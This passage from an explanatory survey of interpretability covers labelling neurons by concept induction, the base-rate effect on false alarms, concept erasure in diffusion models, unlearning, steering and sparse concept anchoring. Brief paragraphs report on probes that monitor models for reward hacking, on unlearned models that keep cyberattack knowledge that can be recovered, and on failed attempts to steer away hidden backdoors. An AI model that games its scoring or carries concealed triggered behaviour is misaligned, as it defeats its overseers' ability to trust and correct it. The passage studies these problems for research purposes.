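*Concept induction* starts from a unit and looks for a matching concept, the reverse of what a mapping network does. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) applied it to a ResNet that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied the 64 neurons in the layer before the output.

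For each neuron, they collected positive examples, which activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples, which reached at most 20%. The pictures came with lists of the objects in them, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then searched for the class, or combination of classes, that best fitted the positive examples and excluded the negative ones. It scored each candidate by *coverage*:

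$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit} + \text{negatives excluded}}{\text{all examples}}.$$

For one neuron, the best candidate label was "crosswalk". The researchers downloaded new pictures of crosswalks, and 88.7% of them activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of pictures for other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. They then used held-back pictures to test whether each confirmed label's pictures activated the neuron significantly more than other pictures did.

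They compared this method with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with common English words, and with GPT-4, which suggested labels from the lists of objects.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the final test | Different confirmed labels | Accuracy with all 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |
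| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 87.6% |

GPT-4 labelled more neurons but often repeated broad names such as "living room", while concept induction produced more specific labels. In a separate study, people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from concept induction, but preferred human-written explanations to both.

The score of 19 out of 20 covers only the labels that had passed the first check. Fifty of the 64 neurons were active on at least one picture, and concept induction failed to confirm a label for 30 of those 50. Many of the rejected labels had nearly perfect coverage. "Spatula, nuts" had a coverage of 0.999, but only 2.4% of the new pictures activated its neuron. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, a useless label can have high coverage, just as a useless probe can have high accuracy on a rare concept.

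The last column of the table gives results for linear classifiers that used the whole layer, including results for labels that failed for single neurons. The layer therefore contains information about many concepts that no single neuron reliably detects. A non-linear classifier did no better on the labels from concept induction, at 91.5%, so a single direction seems enough for most of them.

### False alarms

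A neuron can be active on nearly every picture of its concept and still be a poor detector. The first of the "skyscraper" neurons was active on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures, but also on 54.9% of other pictures. Dalal and colleagues reduced the false positives by requiring several neurons to be active at once.

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscrapers detected | False alarms, any activation | False alarms, above 20% of maximum |
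|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| Two | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| Three | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| Four | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

This works because the neurons respond to the same concept but make different mistakes, as with the three neurons added up for "social security". However, including the fourth neuron makes the group miss many more skyscrapers. The second column applies to any activation above zero, so a higher threshold will detect fewer skyscrapers than the column indicates.

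Dalal and colleagues interpret their false-alarm rates too favourably. Their neuron for "buffet" activates above a fifth of its maximum for 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong, but that share also depends on how many pictures show a buffet. If 10 of 1,000 pictures do, the neuron finds at most 8 of them and gives about 123 false alarms, so about 94% of its detections are wrong.

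The same arithmetic applies to monitoring a model for rare behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. If a model does this in one task in 1,000, a probe that detects every case and has a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about ten false alarms for each real one.

False-alarm rates also depend on where the pictures come from. The crosswalk neuron's activation exceeded a fifth of its maximum for 6.8% of unrelated pictures from a web search, but for 16.4% of those in an annotated collection of scenes. Most of the crosswalk pictures it missed were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in its training data.

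### Choosing what to probe

If labels are available and accuracy matters most, a linear probe on the whole layer is the sensible default. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on 113 tasks, SAE probes did not outperform standard methods on average, even with few labels. A whole-layer probe is also safer for a concept that includes many narrower ones, because it can detect the shared direction in cases that a single SAE feature misses through absorption.

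Using a small set of neurons makes sense when each one detects the concept but has different false alarms, as with skyscrapers. It also helps when a concept has split into a few recognisable parts, such as uppercase and lowercase L. The number of neurons should depend on whether false alarms or misses matter more. In the skyscraper example, adding the fourth neuron cut false alarms by more than half, but about 15% more of the skyscrapers were missed.

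A single neuron is worth trying when there are no labels, or when an auditor needs to compare two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest it will beat a keyword search but not a trained classifier. The crosswalk neuron's false alarms are a reason to set its threshold using the kind of input it will be used on.

Learned features are most useful for exploring a dataset, where missing some cases does little harm. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to find the telltale full stops and the doubtful grammar labels. A researcher should test a feature on translations, as with "living room", and on narrower examples of the concept, as with "short", before relying on it as a detector.

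## What does localisation change for editing concepts?

Developers sometimes want to change what a model does with a concept, for example to stop an image generator from imitating a particular artist. Such an edit can fail by leaving the concept in the model or by damaging other concepts that share the same dimensions.

The two sixteen-dimensional codes from the discussion of probing show how localisation affects both risks. In the concentrated code, one dimension carries the concept, so setting it to zero reduces any probe to chance accuracy. In the spread code, the concept shifts every dimension by 0.5. If an editor zeroes four of them, the remaining shift has length $\sqrt{12 \times 0.25} = 1.73$, and a probe retrained on the other twelve dimensions is right $\Phi(1.73)$, or 96%, of the time, compared with 98% before the edit.

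We now add a second concept to each code. In the concentrated code, it has its own dimension. In the spread code, it shifts half of the dimensions by +0.5 and the other half by −0.5, which puts it at right angles to the first concept. The table covers the case where the editor takes the same number of dimensions from each half.

| Code and edit | Probe for the target concept | Probe for the second concept |
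|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, zero the target's dimension | 50% | 98% |
| Spread, zero 4 dimensions | 96% | 96% |
| Spread, zero 12 dimensions | 84% | 84% |
| Spread, zero all 16 dimensions | 50% | 50% |
| Spread, remove the target's direction | 50% | 98% |

Zeroing dimensions of the spread code harms both concepts equally. The last row uses a different edit, which subtracts from each vector $x$ its component along the target's direction $w$:

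$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

This edit changes all sixteen dimensions but removes one concept completely and leaves the other intact. A concept therefore doesn't have to be localised to be edited cleanly, but the editor has to know its direction accurately. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one, a probe can still detect the target concept about 73% of the time. The two concepts' directions also have to be nearly at right angles. If their cosine were 0.8, removing the first concept would shrink the second one's shift to 60% of its length.

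### Pruning an image generator

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales tried the first kind of edit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a *diffusion model*, which produces a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Their method, described in *ConceptPrune* (2024), looks for the weights that matter most for a concept and sets them to zero, without any retraining. To find the weights for Van Gogh's style, they ran the model on prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and on the same prompts without the style. In each MLP block, they scored the weight $W_{ij}$ that carries neuron $j$'s activation to output $i$ by

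$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert h_j \rVert$ measures how active the neuron was over all the prompts in a set.

Chavhan and colleagues removed a weight only if it passed two tests. With prompts that mentioned Van Gogh, its score had to be among the top few per cent of the weights feeding the same output, and higher than its score with the plain prompts. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both sets of prompts, a weight passes the second test whenever its input neuron is more active for Van Gogh. The method thus finds neurons that respond to the concept and cuts only their strongest connections. They repeated the selection over the early denoising steps, usually the first 10 of 50, and removed every weight that passed both tests in any of them.

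The removed weights made up less than 3% of the searched matrices and about 0.12% of the whole model. In tests with ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the erased object in only 1.8% of the pictures that were supposed to show it, and recognised the other objects 80.4% of the time. UCE, an earlier method that adjusts attention weights without searching for concept neurons, scored 2.7% and 80.2%. Searching for concept neurons therefore erased objects slightly better but had no real advantage in protecting other objects.

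Average scores for unrelated objects can also hide damage to related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few other dog breeds. Pruning "male" neurons to make the model draw women, or the reverse, usually worked, but sometimes the person disappeared from the picture. These neurons evidently encoded part of the concept of a person as well as the person's gender.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes later methods that instead target neurons in the attention blocks, whole transformer blocks, sparse autoencoder features or particular denoising steps. A "localised" edit can therefore range from removing single weights to retraining an entire block, and larger targets are likely to contain more concepts besides the one being edited.

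A model that scores low on an erased object may still hold the concept. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) raised average accuracy on concepts erased by pruning from 8% to 54% without new data or retraining. If only the removed weights had held these concepts, the rest of the model couldn't have helped restore them. The result looks more like a code spread across many dimensions, with some of them zeroed.

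*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's knowledge of it. To tell them apart, the researchers gave edited models contextual cues related to the erased concept, among other tests. They found that more thorough erasure did more harm to unrelated concepts, the same trade-off as in the middle rows of the table.

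### Facts that many neurons share

Language models pose a similar problem, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that 15 of the 18 facts the pair tested required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. That is at most 0.06% of the neurons in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, but too many to find by ablating one neuron at a time. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as the researchers removed more of the relevant neurons, as it would if each neuron carried part of the fact.

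Facts that share neurons are hard to edit separately. Switching off the "John" neuron to weaken the answer about the password-cracking tool would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. A neuron with a single clear meaning can still be a poor target for an edit, because many facts involve that meaning.

In the same report, the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Other neurons presumably still represented a famous Latin American writer, which left enough information for a plausible wrong answer. Using this kind of edit to remove a fact can therefore lead to confident mistakes as well as admissions of ignorance.

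### Knowledge that standard tests miss

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Part of their evidence comes from scoring the same questions differently. A standard test has a model pick a lettered answer, while the alternative compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This is strong evidence that those 14 retained much of the knowledge. It is less informative about the other nine, which may have lost the knowledge or may still have it in a form this scoring doesn't detect.

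Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion in a controlled study. Information that seemed gone in standard tests could reappear when they changed the questions and prompts (Hughes, 2026, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*).

In the sixteen-dimensional example, hiding a concept leaves its shift in the layer but changes what later layers do with it. The concept no longer shows in the output, but a probe on the layer would still find it. Evaluating unlearning therefore requires examining the model's internals as well as its answers. A probe that doesn't find the concept still can't prove it was removed, because the concept may have moved to another layer or taken a form the probe can't detect.

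### Steering with a neuron's own vector

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method adds a multiple of some vector $v$ to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers normally have to obtain $v$ from labelled or paired examples, such as polite and rude answers to the same questions. Shone and Dunlap used the fixed output vectors of existing neurons instead, which need no training. They chose the neurons in the same way as for their detectors. These vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

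The neurons compare better with trained methods at steering than at detecting harmful text. One likely reason is that a detector has to catch every form of a concept, while a steering vector needs only one direction that affects later layers. Even if a neuron for politeness misses half of all polite sentences, its output vector may still make the model more polite.

This edit starts from a single neuron but changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. The main benefit of localisation here is that people can find a suitable vector by looking through a list of neurons.

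Even a vector that steers well may not stand for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to produce such effects, so they don't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave like this. But they are a good reason to test an edit at the strength people will use, and together with any other edits.

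### Does the unit that detects a concept also steer it?

Some earlier results suggest that finding where a model represents a concept often does not show where to edit it. Ablating neurons that detected a person's occupation had little effect on the model's answers, and the residual stream dimensions that best revealed a concept were mostly different from those that made the model write about it.

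When concepts overlap, simple geometry makes the best weights for detecting a concept the wrong direction for editing it. In a two-dimensional layer, for example, one concept might lie along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71). The weights that read the first concept without interference are then (1, −1), and those that read the second are (0, 1.41). Adding (1, 0) to the layer's vector raises the first concept by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding half of the first concept's reading weights, (0.5, −0.5), also raises the first concept by 1, but it lowers the second by 0.71.

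A detector can also respond to a concept without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder features that responded to text about green and promoted words related to green. Both were active when the prompt asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

The two features differ in which later features they influence. The effective feature influences features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other influences features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as in web design. This second feature could also steer the model, but on a different question. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

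To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. A language model then ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that worked. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
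|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Adding information about later features helped, but not enough to make an intervention unnecessary. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. There were only a few groups, and the researchers chose them because their members looked alike, so the usual descriptions may do better on randomly chosen features.

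Probe directions can also fail as steering vectors. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting such behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, so steering can affect some of these backdoors, but in practice the user would not know the trigger.

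Their study also shows that an evaluation can underestimate the damage from an edit. Steering sometimes spoiled the models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests did not detect. Choosing a letter takes only one token, whereas small errors can accumulate over the many tokens of a written answer.

### Correcting a concept unit

In a model with concept units, the designer has already decided which unit to edit for each concept. An expert who sees that the model has misjudged a concept can overwrite its unit for that input and let the rest of the model recompute the answer. Suppose a model that adds two digits reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other. Its sums are then right about 90% of the time. Correcting one digit in every pair raises this to 95%, and correcting both makes every sum right.

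In a concept embedding model, a correction replaces the concept's whole block. For example, if the object isn't red, the block for "red" changes from the mixture (1.7, 0.9) to (−1, 0). Hill and colleagues' hierarchical model also accepts corrections to narrower concepts. Someone who knows that a dish contains onions can correct that concept alone, and the vector for "contains vegetables" changes with it. Hill and colleagues report that corrections at different levels improved task accuracy.

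Correcting a concept unit can improve classification by several percentage points, as in Galliamov and colleagues' tests on animal pictures. But leakage can make the correction harmful, because it erases whatever extra information the unit was passing to the classifier.

Reasoning shortcuts cause a different problem, because correcting one concept can make a right answer wrong. In the model that computes the XOR of two bits, each unit holds the opposite of its bit. For the bits (0, 1), the units hold (1, 0), and the rule gives the correct answer of 1. If an expert sets the first unit to its true value, the units hold (0, 0) and the answer becomes 0. Correcting only one unit makes the answer wrong for all four inputs, and correcting the other unit as well makes it right again.

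This recovery depends on the fixed rule, which gives the right answer whenever all the units have their true values. A learned classifier might not, because it may never have been trained on the true values. Partial corrections can make answers worse in both kinds of model, but complete corrections guarantee the right answer only with a correct fixed rule. An expert who corrects concepts one at a time should watch for answers that get worse, a sign that the units don't represent the concepts they are named after.

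### Choosing a concept's dimensions during training

Most concept bottleneck models require labels for every concept they use. Other training methods aim to put only selected concepts in known places and leave the rest of the network unconstrained.

*Concept whitening* replaces a standard normalisation step with one that removes correlations between a layer's coordinates and then rotates them, so that examples of a chosen concept line up with a chosen axis. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) note in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* that this doesn't reduce the network's performance. But this alignment doesn't keep other concepts off the axis or stop the chosen concept from appearing elsewhere, which fits the method's poor impurity scores.

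*Gradient routing* controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every example can update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the updates by a mask that depends on the example, so pictures labelled "red" might update only the weights connected to the first ten dimensions of a layer. Deleting those dimensions after training should remove much of what the network learned from these pictures. Red pictures that lack a label can still update the whole layer.

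*Weight-sparse transformers* are trained with most of their weights kept at zero, so each neuron receives input from few others and affects few others. Even a circuit with few neurons can have a great many connections, as the one for subject-verb agreement did. Reducing the number of connections should make it easier to work out what else an edit will affect. This training doesn't choose a place for each concept, so the designer still has to find the concept before editing it.

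### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski's method, *Sparse Concept Anchoring*, fixes the positions of a few concepts using very few labels. They tested it on small autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five hidden dimensions and then rebuild it. Each autoencoder rescales every hidden vector $z$ to length 1, so the dot product of two colours' vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

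The researchers assigned "red" to the first dimension, which makes its anchor $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ in the four-dimensional network. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt colour plus two further terms. The first applies to every pair of colours in a batch of size $B$ and keeps them from crowding together:

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} (z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}.$$

The high power restricts the penalty to colours in almost the same place. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.00003. The second term applies just to colours labelled red, and pulls them towards the anchor:

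$$1 - z \cdot v.$$

It is 0 at the anchor, 1 at right angles to it and 2 on the opposite side. Each term has its own weight, which changes during training.

Some concepts need more than one dimension. For these, the method chooses a set of dimensions $D$ and penalises whatever lies outside it:

$$\sum_{i \notin D} z_i^2.$$

Some of the networks used this penalty term to confine vivid colours to the first two dimensions. A vivid colour at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has no penalty, while one at (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) has a penalty of 0.64. With this term, the hues formed a circle, like a colour wheel.

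On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) were labelled "red". The labels were also noisy, because the researchers assigned them with a probability proportional to how red a colour was, so the same colour could be labelled in one batch and not in another. This small number of labels is enough because the autoencoder already gives similar colours similar vectors, so pulling a few reds towards the anchor also pulls similar colours towards it.

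Once "red" has a known place, an editor can remove it in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the component along the anchor while the network runs:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\, v.$$

This is the same operation as removing a direction from the spread code, and the editor can switch it off. *Weight ablation* permanently sets all weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The network then rescales the remaining vector to length 1.

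The table shows how much each edit raised the average squared error in the rebuilt colour. Before the edits, this error rounded to 0.00. For comparison, replacing pure red with medium grey gives an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour gives 0.33 on average.

| Colour | Attraction only, suppression | Attraction only, ablation | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, ablation |
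|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first design, ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Training had pulled red to the positive end of the first axis but had not kept other colours away from the negative end, where cyan, the opposite of red, had evidently ended up. The axis detected red well, since a high value always meant red, but it was a poor target for deletion. Taken literally, the suppression formula would also remove cyan's component. Suppression left cyan unharmed, so the researchers presumably subtracted only positive components.

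The second design solves the problem by adding two repulsion terms, $\max(0, z \cdot v)$ and $z_1^2$, which push all colours away from the anchor and out of the first dimension. Repulsion dominates early in training and clears the dimension, and the anchor term then pulls red back in. Ablation then removed red without measurable harm to the other colours in the table. An editor can thus safely delete a concept's dimension only if no other concept shares it, so training has to keep other concepts out as well as attract the target concept.

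These are favourable results, because each design's figures come from one model that the researchers chose out of 60 for its selectivity. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it (1 is a perfect score). Suppression in the first design averaged 0.95 across the runs and varied little. Ablation in the second design averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some of those networks must have lost other colours too.

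Even in the selected models, removing red also damaged related colours. The damage from suppression grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red, and the damage from ablation grew with the cube of that similarity. A colour half as similar to red as red itself would lose about a quarter as much as red under suppression and an eighth as much under ablation. An editor may want this for shades of red, but the same effect removed other dog breeds along with the English springer.

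The networks had only one or two small hidden layers on each side of the compressed vector, and colours are unusually easy to label and compare. Fraser and Wielopolski expect concepts in language to need a larger share of labelled examples. With many anchored concepts, the attraction and repulsion terms may also conflict. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each block, so a concept could bypass the layer where the designer anchored it. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest trying the method next on language models about the size of GPT-2.
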